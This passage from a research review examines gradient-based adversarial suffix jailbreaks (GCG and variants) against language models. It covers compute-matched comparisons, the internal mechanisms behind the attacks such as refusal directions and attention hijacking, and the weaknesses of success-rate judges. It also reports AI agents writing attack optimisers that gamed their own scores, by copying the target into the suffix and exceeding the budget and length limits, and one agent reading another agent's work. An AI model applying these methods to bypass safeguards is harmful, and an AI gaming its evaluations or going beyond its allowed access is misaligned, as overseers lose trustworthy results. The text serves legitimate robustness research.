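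The method can't guarantee a low final loss. If an attacker controls only one position, as in the earlier example of half A and half B, no other position can compensate. With many positions, the search may also fix a token before the gradient indicates which combination works. An adaptive pace reduces this risk by keeping more tokens available while the target string is still unlikely.

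## Comparing the variants at equal compute

Most GCG variants beat the original in the papers that introduced them, but these gains can't be added up or used to rank the variants, because GCG's own results vary between papers. Its success rate on single requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat was 13 per cent in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 69 per cent in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A variant with a success rate of 70 per cent could therefore be much better than GCG or only slightly better.

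The papers differ in their models, requests, search budgets and ways of judging success. Zhang and Wei stopped each single-request search after only 20 steps and used a keyword check to judge success, while Jia and colleagues also checked replies by hand. Li and colleagues tested Faster-GCG on five models released between July 2023 and February 2026 and reported an average success rate of 78.1 per cent.

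Success rate also doesn't account for how much work each success took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that decreases as an attack uses more iterations. This scoring lowered GCG's results by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points across three model families but did not change those of a one-step attack.

Another problem is that researchers usually tune a new method until it works well but run older methods with their published settings, as Jia and colleagues did with the attacks they used for comparison. Some of the reported gain may come from the tuning rather than the new idea.

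### Thirty-three methods on one task

*Claudini* removes most of these differences. It compares 33 attack methods, published between 2019 and 2026, on five models. Each method had a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to find a 15-token suffix that would make the model produce ten randomly chosen tokens.

A forward pass counts as 2 · N · n operations, where N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and n is the number of input and output tokens. With 7 billion parameters and 50 tokens, a forward pass takes 7 × 10¹¹ operations. The budget allows about 140,000 of these passes, or 280 default GCG steps, a little over half the length of the original runs. With 2 billion parameters, it allows about 970 steps, which may be one reason many methods reached much lower losses on Gemma 2 2B than on the larger models.

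Random targets isolate the optimiser because they contain nothing that should trigger a refusal. The choice of target string can't help one method more than another, and no judge has to interpret the reply. The researchers also removed most components designed for jailbreaks, such as TAO-Attack's refusal penalty, but kept TAO-Attack's rule for ranking tokens.

The test therefore leaves out much of what makes a jailbreak succeed. It doesn't measure whether a method makes a refusal less likely or finds an opening that the model will continue into a full answer.

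The table shows the average loss per target token across the five models. "After tuning" means after an automatic tool tried 100 combinations of settings for that method. The researchers tuned 25 methods and ran the 12 most successful on new targets.

| Method | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gradient GCG | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| TAO-Attack (ranking rule only) | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
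| Multi-coordinate GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | – |
| Faster-GCG | 10.8 | – |
| Random search (PRS) | 12.3 | – |

Even the better methods were usually far from producing the whole target. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2 per cent for each token, and all ten tokens together then have a probability of

e^(−44.3) ≈ 6 × 10⁻²⁰

The test thus measures how far each search gets within the budget, rather than how often it succeeds.

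GCG's lead over AutoPrompt is much larger than any variant's lead over GCG. This supports Zou and colleagues' finding that testing swaps at every position made a big difference.

Tuning GCG's settings reduced its loss to 3.26, about the same as the best variants achieved with default settings. Comparing tuned methods is fairer, and multi-coordinate GCG's lead over GCG then shrinks from 0.55 to 0.06. MAC's lead only falls from 0.58 to 0.52, so momentum seems to provide a benefit that tuning GCG doesn't.

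The best tuned loss, 2.51, came from the full version of skip-gradient GCG, which also replaces part of the gradient with the movement of an internal representation. With default settings, its loss was 3.43, slightly worse than damping alone. Differences of a few tenths mean little in either column, because the standard deviation for a single model is usually between 1 and 2.

Settings that work on one model can also fail on another. Tuning cut the loss of ADC, the relaxation that tightens gradually, from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen2.5-7B but raised it from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2-7B.

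The four methods that use no gradient had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7, all far worse than GCG. One of them, RAILS, had matched gradient-based methods on jailbreaks. The gradient appears to help, at least for random targets, but the evidence isn't conclusive because these methods also differ from GCG in other ways.

### Why some methods ranked so low

Some of the low rankings are due to how the researchers adapted the methods. SlotGCG normally spreads its tokens through the request, but here it had to work inside a suffix half filled with fixed random tokens, and its average loss was 11.2. Mask-GCG couldn't remove tokens because every method had to use the same suffix length.

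Faster-GCG needed no such changes, but its loss was 10.8, although its own paper reports a 78.1 per cent success rate. The loss ranged from 3.93 on Gemma 2 2B to 15.10 on Gemma 7B. The penalty for distant embeddings may be partly responsible. Embeddings differ in scale between models, so a penalty strength that suits one model could overwhelm the gradient on another.

Random search is the clearest example of how much results depend on the task. PRS changes suffix tokens at random and keeps changes that lower the loss. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared it with GCG and three other attacks on 300 HarmBench requests, and also counted arithmetic operations. As judged by HarmBench's model, PRS succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and GCG on 28 per cent, averaged over ten models. On Llama 3 8B,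 the rates were 95 and 9 per cent.

*Claudini* found the reverse order. In the tests by Boreiko and colleagues, PRS placed the request inside a handwritten template, while GCG added only a suffix. *Claudini* removed the template, along with PRS's prepared starting suffixes and its focus on the first target token. The random search itself is a weak optimiser, so the template probably accounts for much of PRS's success on harmful requests. Neither comparison gave GCG the same template, which would help to settle this.

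The HarmBench comparison is more informative for an attacker who wants a harmful reply, because the attacker cares about the complete method. The random targets are better for testing whether a new way of choosing tokens improves the search.

### Optimisers written by AI agents

The researchers also had AI agents write new attack methods, a procedure they call autoresearch. Each agent repeats the same cycle:

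1. It reads the code of existing methods, the results so far and its own notes.
2. It writes a new optimiser.
3. It runs the optimiser with a fixed suffix length, compute budget and set of targets.
4. It records the main idea and what to try next.

In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, wrote 124 versions for random targets on Qwen2.5-7B. Each agent used five GPUs and an ordinary $20 to $200 subscription.

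In the early versions, combining improvements from different papers did not always lower the loss. Skip-gradient GCG alone reached a loss of 3.78 on the training targets. A version that combined its damping with momentum reached 4.15, and another that also added multiple restarts and ACG's schedules reached 5.24. Combining skip-gradient damping with ADC brought the loss down to 0.54 after some tuning. Most later versions changed only the settings, and the best of them reached 0.12. In a separate run, an agent using Kimi K2.6 arrived at the same combination.

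Two of Claude's methods, versions 53 and 82, tied for the lowest average on new targets, at 1.85. The best of the tuned methods from the literature averaged 2.51, after about 2,500 tuning trials across the 25 methods. The next table shows how version 82 compared on each model.

| Model | GCG | GCG, tuned | ADC | Version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 8.62 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 6.63 | 4.49 |
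| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 4.25 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 0.77 |

Version 82 did worse than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B, and much worse than tuned GCG. ADC is weak on that model, and the agent's changes only partly made up for it. Those changes made ADC worse on Gemma 2 2B. Nearly two thirds of version 82's average improvement over ADC comes from Qwen2.5-7B, the model for which the agent developed it.

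Without that model, version 82 averaged 2.25, close to the 2.33 of tuned MAC. But overfitting to Qwen can't explain the whole result, because on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, which the agents never used during development, version 53 averaged 0.54 and tuned MAC 1.62. The agents seem to have found an optimiser that is very effective on some models but not the best on all of them.

The choice of agent also mattered. On new targets for Qwen2.5-7B, the best methods from Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 reached losses of 0.26 and 0.24. GPT-5.5's best legitimate method reached 2.10, only a little better than tuned skip-gradient GCG at 2.45, and GLM-5.1's best reached 3.64.

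The agents mostly recombined published ideas, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm among the results. The most original additions were ways to restart or disturb a search that had stopped improving. The researchers suggest that the set-up may have limited the agents, which had to run a complete attack to try each idea, whereas a person would test smaller pieces first. The researchers therefore regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. This is plausible, but they didn't test a more flexible set-up.

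### Gaming the score

The agents sometimes found ways to lower the reported loss without improving the optimiser. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that a ten-token target fits inside a 15-token suffix. It copied the target into the starting suffix, which made the attacked model likely to repeat the target. The researchers told it to stop and left this version out of the main comparison.

The shortcut reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen2.5-7B, which means that the model would produce a typical target in full about two times in three. Ordinary GCG only got the loss down to 7.62 on the same model. Its search was therefore missing suffixes that work very well, as it had missed good solutions in the earlier tests on solvable problems.

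In a separate run, Claude gamed the evaluation after about 95 versions. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, looked for lucky random seeds and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one, so that compute from earlier runs didn't count against the budget. The training loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the changes didn't help on new targets.

In another experiment, the researchers gave agents GCG but not the library of other methods, which could show how much the agents depended on published ideas. The Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, noticed that a Claude run was using the same graphics processors, read Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from a point before the agent had seen Claude's work, so that the experiment would still test what the agent could do from GCG alone.

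Because of these incidents, the training loss is a poor measure of progress. Testing on fresh targets exposed the changes Claude made, but copying the target also worked on fresh targets, so someone had to read the code to see that it wasn't a better optimiser.

### Results on hardened models

The researchers also tested the agents' methods on two models designed to resist misuse. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an OpenAI model for classifying unsafe content, and Meta-SecAlign-70B has extra training to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text.

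| Model | Best existing method | Best agent-written method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 82% | 100% |

The agents developed the methods on other models using random targets, so the 100 per cent success rate on Meta-SecAlign didn't come from fitting the attack to that model. The test used 50 instructions, and an attack succeeded if it made the model print one chosen, harmless word. The evaluation fed tokens directly to the model without checking that each suffix would produce the same tokens after being converted to text and back, so the success rate might be lower for an attacker who could submit only text.

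The existing methods did much worse in an earlier version of *Claudini*. The best of them succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time on the safeguard model and 56 per cent on Meta-SecAlign, while the agents' methods reached 40 and 100 per cent. In the later version, the agents' result on Meta-SecAlign was the same, but their lead shrank from 44 to 18 percentage points because the existing methods did better, so the strength of the baselines can affect a comparison as much as the new method does.

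### A minimum test for defences

The researchers argue that every defence should at least be tested against automated search of this kind, and that a defence that can't withstand it can't credibly be called robust. There is good evidence for the first claim. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, tested ten defences on five models and found that testing with fixed attacks often made the defences look much more effective than they were.

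Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Heads of Security*. The group, which includes several of the *Claudini* researchers, ran the same kind of loop for 50 trials against a new defence of their own. They also tested the original attack and the improved one on an undefended model and on a version trained with an existing defence. The original attack succeeded 55 per cent of the time on the undefended model and 71 per cent on the defended one, which made the existing defence look harmful. With the improved attack, the rates were 82 and 83 per cent, so the apparent difference between the models had come from the weaker attack.

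It is less clear what should count as withstanding the search. The attack needed roughly three times as much compute to reach a 50 per cent success rate against the new defence as against the other two models. But with the full budget, it still succeeded on 90 of 100 goals in one benchmark. A strict pass-or-fail rule would reject the defence despite the considerable extra compute the attack needed. Reporting success rates at several compute budgets would be more useful.

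The search also has to measure how often each attack succeeds, because choosing by loss alone can select the wrong one. In the trials by Shilov and colleagues, the attack with the lowest average loss, 0.245, succeeded on none of six development cases, while another with a higher loss, 0.344, succeeded on three.

Compute limits how widely developers can apply the test. When Shilov and colleagues raised the budget fiftyfold for a 70-billion-parameter model, they had enough compute for only 20 cases. The attack succeeded on 12 cases without a defence, 6 with the existing defence and 7 with the new one. The sample is too small to show which defence was better.

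A model that passes may still be vulnerable to a different agent, a larger budget or another kind of attack. The search also requires white-box access, so it gives only indirect evidence about attackers who can only send text. *AutoDojo* found that some defences built into the system around the model still gave protection under adaptive attack, which a suffix search against the model alone wouldn't measure. Automated search is therefore a reasonable minimum test for claims that a model itself resists optimised text, provided that its developers have the compute to run it.

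## What the suffix does inside the model

GCG selects a suffix because it lowers the loss, but this doesn't explain why a string that looks like noise changes the model's answer. Researchers look for an explanation in the model's activations (its internal representations). They have proposed that the suffix suppresses an internal signal for refusal, draws attention away from the request, or carries a feature such as a style of answer. More than one of these could be true, since they concern different parts of the model's computation.

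### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models. At a given layer and token position, let μ be the average activation over 128 harmful requests and ν the average over 128 harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference

r = μ − ν

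They computed r at every layer and each template token after the request, then kept the vector that best controlled refusals on a separate set of requests.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, with μ = (6, 2) and ν = (2, 2). Then r = (4, 0), so the refusal direction lies along the first coordinate. Scaling r to length 1 gives r̂ = (1, 0), and the refusal component of an activation x is r̂ · x. For a request with activation (6, 3), that component is 6.

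Arditi and colleagues then changed the component to see whether it affects behaviour. They erased it at every layer and token position:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In the example, this turns (6, 3) into (0, 3). The models then answered harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding r to the activations at one layer instead made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

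"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with one adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The activation at the last prompt token aligned strongly with the refusal direction when there was no suffix, and the alignment stayed high with random suffixes. The adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests, so adding random text doesn't explain the effect.

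That test covered one suffix and one small model, but Ball and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger set of GCG suffixes from four models. They measured how far a suffix moves the activation against the refusal direction (the "push") and how far it moves the activation perpendicular to it (the orthogonal shift). If a suffix moves the example request from (6, 3) to (2, 5), the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

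They used these measures to predict whether a suffix would work on requests it wasn't optimised for. With the other measures held at their averages, raising the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which raised the odds on two models and lowered them on the other two. On Vicuna, the alignment of the original request with the refusal direction mattered more than the push.

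What the direction represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They also cite earlier work that found little change in a model's representation of harmfulness when a suffix was present. *HARC* (2026) found that separate directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which may explain that result. A suffix might therefore suppress the refusal signal but leave a harm signal that a detector could find. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on protecting models from attacks that remove the refusal direction, cites work that found several independent ones.

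### Attention to the suffix

Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much of that token's information it passes on. Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally gave most weight to the harmful request, but with the adversarial suffix they shifted to the suffix and contributed much less to the refusal direction. This suggests that the suffix suppresses the refusal signal by shifting these heads' attention away from the request.

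In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested which attention paths the attack needs. They took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2 2B and blocked attention between the suffix and one later group of tokens at a time. Nearly every attack failed when the template tokens just before the reply couldn't attend to the suffix. Blocking the other paths only occasionally stopped an attack.

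To test whether those template tokens matter only because they help produce the agreeable opening, Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the opening themselves and blocked the same path again. For most suffixes, more than 60 per cent of the attacks still failed, so the suffix does more than force the first few tokens, where safety training is concentrated. They also copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests. In most of the 300 pairs, the failed attack then succeeded.

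They measured the suffix's influence with a dominance score. If Y is the total attention output at the last template token in one layer, and Yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, the score is

D = (Yₛ · Y) / (Y · Y)

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. If Y = (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the suffix's score is 12/16 = 0.75, and the other tokens together score 0.25. Unlike an attention weight, this score also reflects what information a token passes on.

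Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. The rank correlation across 350 suffixes was 0.55 in layer 20, which leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained. The pattern persisted among attacks that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful replies.

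Ben-Tov and colleagues then weakened the effect while the model was running. They ranked the contributions from the user's message to the final template tokens by attention weight and reduced the top 1 per cent to a tenth of their size. The success rate of a set of attacks fell from 60 per cent to 9 per cent on Gemma 2, 16 per cent on Qwen2.5 and 24 per cent on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. These results support the attention account, but the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models. A search against the modified models might find suffixes that work in another way.

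### Prefixes that work without drawing most of the attention

Eddoubi and colleagues found an apparent exception in February 2026. For successful attacks on Llama-2, they measured how much the target string's tokens attended to the adversarial tokens and to the request. Suffixes received more of the attention in later layers, as expected. When the adversarial tokens were placed before the request as prefixes, they received more attention in the early layers, but most layers attended mainly to the request, and the attacks still succeeded. The other models showed the same trend.

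This rules out the simple claim that an attack works only if most layers attend mainly to the adversarial tokens. It is weaker evidence against the account of Ben-Tov and colleagues, who looked at attention from the final template tokens, before the reply begins. Eddoubi and colleagues looked at attention from the reply itself, which Ben-Tov and colleagues had found to matter much less for suffixes.

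Unlike a suffix, a prefix can change the activations of the request, because the request comes after it. Later tokens may therefore receive information from the prefix by attending to the request. The early attention to prefixes is compatible with this, but the measurements don't show whether it happens. Blocking the request tokens from attending to the prefix, and separately blocking the template tokens from doing so, would test this.

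### Suffixes as features

A suffix may also work because the model treats it as a cue for a certain kind of answer. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a harmless cue could stop a model from refusing. They had a model answer 1,000 harmless requests either in poems or point by point. They then optimised one suffix to produce each style, using a continuous relaxation instead of GCG, and added the suffixes to new requests. The table gives the results for suffixes made of real tokens. People checked the style, and GPT-4 judged the answers to 520 AdvBench requests.

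| Model | Style of the suffix | Harmless requests answered in that style | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Poem | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Point by point | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Poem | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Point by point | 88.6% | 88.3% |

The point-by-point suffix broke most refusals on Llama-2 even though its training data contained nothing harmful. The poem suffix imposed its style on harmless requests just as reliably but broke no refusals, so a strong feature isn't enough to break them. A point-by-point format may make it harder for the model to begin with a refusal, while the model can easily write a refusal as a poem.

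Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's last activation with and without the request, using suffixes made of free vectors. With the poem suffix, the activation correlated at 0.95 with the activation for the harmful request alone. With the point-by-point suffix, it was closer to the activation for the suffix alone, with a correlation of 0.78. How strongly a suffix influences the last activation therefore seems to matter as well as its style, which fits the attention account.

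Zhao and colleagues then trained suffixes on harmful answers and added them to harmless requests. Some of these suffixes consistently gave the replies a recognisable feature, such as programming content or repeated phrases. But they found these examples by reading the replies, and they acknowledge that other suffixes produced no visible feature. Their results show that an attack suffix can carry a feature, but not that GCG suffixes usually work this way.

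### Adding attention to the loss

If drawing attention to the suffix helps an attack, a search could aim for it directly. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, used the loss

w₁ · L(s) − w₂ · A(s)

where L is the target loss, A is the average attention from the target string to the suffix in the last layer, and w₁ and w₂ set the balance. They had noticed that attention to the suffix and the success rate rose together during GCG runs on Llama-2. This alone is weak evidence of a cause, because many quantities change as a search progresses.

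Over 100 AdvBench requests on each of seven models, AttnGCG's extra attention term raised the average success rate from 64.3 to 70.6 per cent as judged by GPT-4, and from 74.1 to 78.0 per cent by a keyword check. Under GPT-4, the rate rose on every model, from 1 percentage point on Mistral to 12 on Gemma 7B. In the attention maps that Wang and colleagues examined, attention to the request fell from 0.058 at the start to 0.046 with GCG and 0.042 with AttnGCG. Ordinary GCG produced about three quarters of AttnGCG's drop without the extra term, which may be why adding it helped only modestly.

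Ben-Tov and colleagues instead added a term to the search objective that rewarded attention from the final template tokens to the suffix, across most layers. They optimised each suffix on a single request and measured the share of all test requests on which it worked. The average share rose from 2.1 to 9.5 per cent on Llama 3.1, from 11.2 to 20.9 per cent on Gemma 2, and from 35.1 to 38.6 per cent on Qwen2.5. Starting an ordinary GCG search from a handwritten jailbreak mostly gave similar gains, so the attention term isn't the only way to get them. But the handwritten jailbreaks already had high dominance scores, so this result is also compatible with the attention account.

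### Suppressing the refusal direction

Huang and colleagues added the refusal direction to the loss in a method called IRIS:

(1 − β) · L(s) + β · Σ (r̂ · h)²

The sum runs over the activations h of the last input token at every layer, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Squaring the refusal component makes the search push it toward zero. Huang and colleagues also replaced the target string with the reply the model gave when they erased its refusal direction.

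On Llama-3, the success rate on 50 requests rose from 2 per cent with GCG to 58 per cent, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. Most of the gain seems to come from the refusal term, since a version with the ordinary target string reached 50 per cent. The workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reported over 56 per cent in 2024. The suffixes also transferred better than ordinary ones. On Vicuna, for instance, success rose from 12 to 82 per cent, although on Llama-2 it reached only 8 per cent. Suppressing the direction in one model therefore seems to exploit something that several other models share.

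A gain this large makes the refusal direction a useful target, but it doesn't prove that successful GCG suffixes work by suppressing that direction. The new term also changes the gradient, which may help the search avoid poor local minima. Comparing it with a term based on an unrelated direction could separate these effects.

Ball and colleagues came close to that comparison on Llama 3.2 1B. They rewarded the push away from refusal in one set of searches and the orthogonal shift in another. With the best of six weights, rewarding the push raised the success rate across request-suffix pairs from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, and rewarding the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. The second result rests on only 100 suffixes per setting, so it doesn't show which term is better. But the gain from the orthogonal shift suggests that suppressing refusal isn't the only thing that matters.

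In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) dropped the target string and used activation-guided searches only to reduce the refusal component or make it negative. They compared five losses for this purpose on Llama-2-7B-Chat, running each search for 200 steps. The table shows two of these losses alongside ordinary GCG and direct erasure of the refusal direction.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful, by Llama Guard | Harmful, by HarmBench |
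|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress at one layer and position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suppress at all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Erase the direction | 98% | 54% | 62% |

By the keyword check, suppressing the refusal direction everywhere with a suffix was almost as effective as erasing it. But the judge models rated hardly any of the answers harmful with the suffixes, compared with more than half when the direction was erased. Erasure leaves the rest of the request's representation in place. A suffix can lower the refusal component by confusing the model or changing the subject, and a loss without a target string does nothing to prevent that. Huang and colleagues kept a target string, which may be why their suffixes produced harmful answers much more often.

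The broadest loss removed the most refusal phrases, so Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal is distributed across the model. They acknowledge that a broader loss might simply give the search more information. The HarmBench scores don't support the distributed explanation, since suppressing one location produced slightly more harmful answers than suppressing all of them. Ordinary GCG also scored zero with both judges after these short runs, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the losses would compare in a full-length attack.

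## Success rates and how they are judged

Cakar and colleagues found that ordinary GCG succeeded on 76 per cent of requests according to a keyword check and on none according to two judge models, even though both methods scored the same replies.

### Four ways to count a success

An exact-match test requires the model to output a given string word for word. A keyword check counts any reply as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A human reader or a judge model checks whether the reply does what the user asked.

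Suppose a chatbot refuses questions about baking, and an attack uses the target string "Sure, here is how to bake bread:". The table shows how three replies would score.

| Reply | Exact match | Keyword check | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is how to bake bread: pick a good recipe and follow it." | Success | Success | Failure |
| "I'm sorry you had to wait. Mix flour, water, yeast and salt, let the dough rise and bake it." | Failure | Failure | Success |
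| "Lamp tram tram cloud" | Failure | Success | Failure |

A judge model told to accept any reasonable attempt might count the first reply as a success, while one given stricter instructions would reject it because it contains no recipe.

Human readers also need instructions for judging replies, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sets out detailed rules. A clear attempt at the harmful task counts as a success even if it contains mistakes, such as errors in computer code, so that a model doesn't appear safe merely because it is incompetent. Vague or very short replies don't count, nor do replies that only discuss the subject.

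People labelled about 600 replies under these rules, and Mazeika and colleagues compared their labels with the verdicts of several automatic methods. The keyword check agreed with people 69.9 per cent of the time, GPT-4 88.4 per cent, and HarmBench's own judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, 93.2 per cent. Guessing would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time, because roughly half the replies were successes. The HarmBench judge may do less well on new replies, because it was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, and Mazeika and colleagues had tuned GPT-4's instructions on these same replies.

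The keyword check also did badly on unusual replies, wrongly counting 72 per cent of a set of random harmless paragraphs as successes. Changing the number of tokens the model generated could shift the success rate it measured by up to 30 per cent. A short reply may end before it reaches a refusal phrase.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a success rate. If p is the true rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then

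measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, compared their GPT-based judge with five people and found that it missed 14 per cent of successes and counted 12 per cent of failures as successes. They also report an accuracy of 92 per cent, but these error rates imply one between 86 and 88 per cent. At these error rates, a true success rate of 5 per cent would be measured as 16 per cent, and one of 90 per cent as 79 per cent. An overly lenient judge therefore distorts low success rates the most.

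### The same replies under two checks

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* compares a keyword check with GPT-4o as a judge. The experiments ran GCG ten times for each request on three models. The requests came from AdvBench and a set of coding requests written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Requests | Keyword check | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
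| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | – | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | – | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, GPT-4o rejected at least 33 per cent of the attacks on Qwen that keyword matching had counted as successes, and at least 42 per cent of those on Llama. Ordinary judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop. A judge with the error rates that Xie and colleagues measured would report a true success rate of 93 per cent as 81 per cent, still well above GPT-4o's 62.6 per cent.

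The keyword check couldn't detect refusals by GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, because the model's reasoning rarely contained any of the listed phrases.

### Whether larger models resist better

The researchers concluded that larger models resist GCG better, and suggested that their losses are harder to optimise. Three models can't establish this, because they come from three companies with different training methods and only the largest reasons before answering. The search was also small. It tested 100 candidates in each of 200 steps, or 20,000 in total, about a thirteenth of the 256,000 in the original experiments. A search this small may be enough for an easy model but stop too early on a difficult one.

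Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes some of these problems. The table gives the success rates that Mazeika and colleagues measured for GCG on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, which resemble AdvBench's.

| Family | 7B | 13B or 14B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 34.5% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Orca 2 | 56.0% | 58.0% | – |
| Qwen Chat | 79.5% | 83.5% | – |
| Baichuan 2 | 80.5% | 87.0% | – |
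| Koala | 82.5% | 83.0% | – |
| Vicuna | 90.0% | 87.0% | – |

Success rates varied little with size within a model family, but ranged from 34.5 to 90.0 per cent across the 7B models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. More than a year later, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* claimed to have attacked a 20B model directly "for the first time", although GCG had already succeeded on the 70B version of Llama 2 in these tests.

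Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used GCG to attack Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. GCG's success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steadily as model size increased. The researchers attribute this to safety training, because larger models learned more from each example in their separate training experiments.

Each model was tested only on requests it had refused before the attack, so that answers it would have given without a suffix didn't count as successful attacks. The largest model had refused 98 per cent of the requests, but the smallest had refused only 56 per cent. A model that refuses so inconsistently may be close to answering many of the requests it does refuse. This could explain part of the trend with model size, and also why HarmBench, whose smallest models had 7 billion parameters, found no such trend.

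For models without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. Howe and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family to classify text and used GCG to make them give the wrong label. On film reviews, the success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent for a model with 7.6 million parameters to under 20 per cent for one with about 12 billion. On spam detection, one model was more vulnerable than a model 50 times smaller.

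Testing a suffix takes more computation on a larger model. A forward pass on a 14B model takes about 28 times as much as one on a 0.5B model, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computation can test only about a twenty-eighth as many suffixes. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with the amount of computation spent on the attack. A larger model can therefore be harder to break with a given amount of computation even if it is no harder to break in a given number of steps.

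### Four success rates for one model

Llama-2-7B-Chat is the most common test of GCG, but its published success rate on single requests varies widely.

| Source | Requests | Who or what counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | First 100 AdvBench behaviours | A "reasonable attempt", with human judgement where needed | 56% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | The same 100 | Keyword check | 69% |
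| Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | 200 standard HarmBench behaviours | HarmBench's judge | 34.5% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues, 2026 | 100 random AdvBench behaviours | GPT-4 | 40% |

Chance accounts for some of the difference between these rates. With 100 requests, each rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the gap between 56 and 69 per cent could be mostly luck. Luck is very unlikely to explain most of a gap as wide as that between 40 and 69 per cent.

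The method of counting successes probably explains most of the wider gap. On Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate under GPT-4o was 58 per cent of the rate under the keyword check. Applying the same ratio to the 69 per cent measured by Zhao and colleagues gives 40 per cent, the rate Eddoubi and colleagues found. The exact match is a coincidence, because the models and judges differ, but the keyword check can clearly inflate a result by this much.

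Other causes are harder to rule out. Zhao and colleagues used 500 steps, as in the original experiments, but don't explain why their baseline was higher. Eddoubi and colleagues don't state the number of steps. Software can also affect success rates, as the tokenisation fixes in *AdversariaLLM* showed. Andy Zou, the first author of the GCG paper, also worked on HarmBench, where GCG scored 34.5 per cent with new requests and a new judge.

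### GCG against rival attacks in 2024

HarmBench tested 18 attacks on 33 models and defences with the same judge and reply length. The next table shows success rates on HarmBench's standard behaviours for three models. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, TAP explores several rewrites in parallel, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks.

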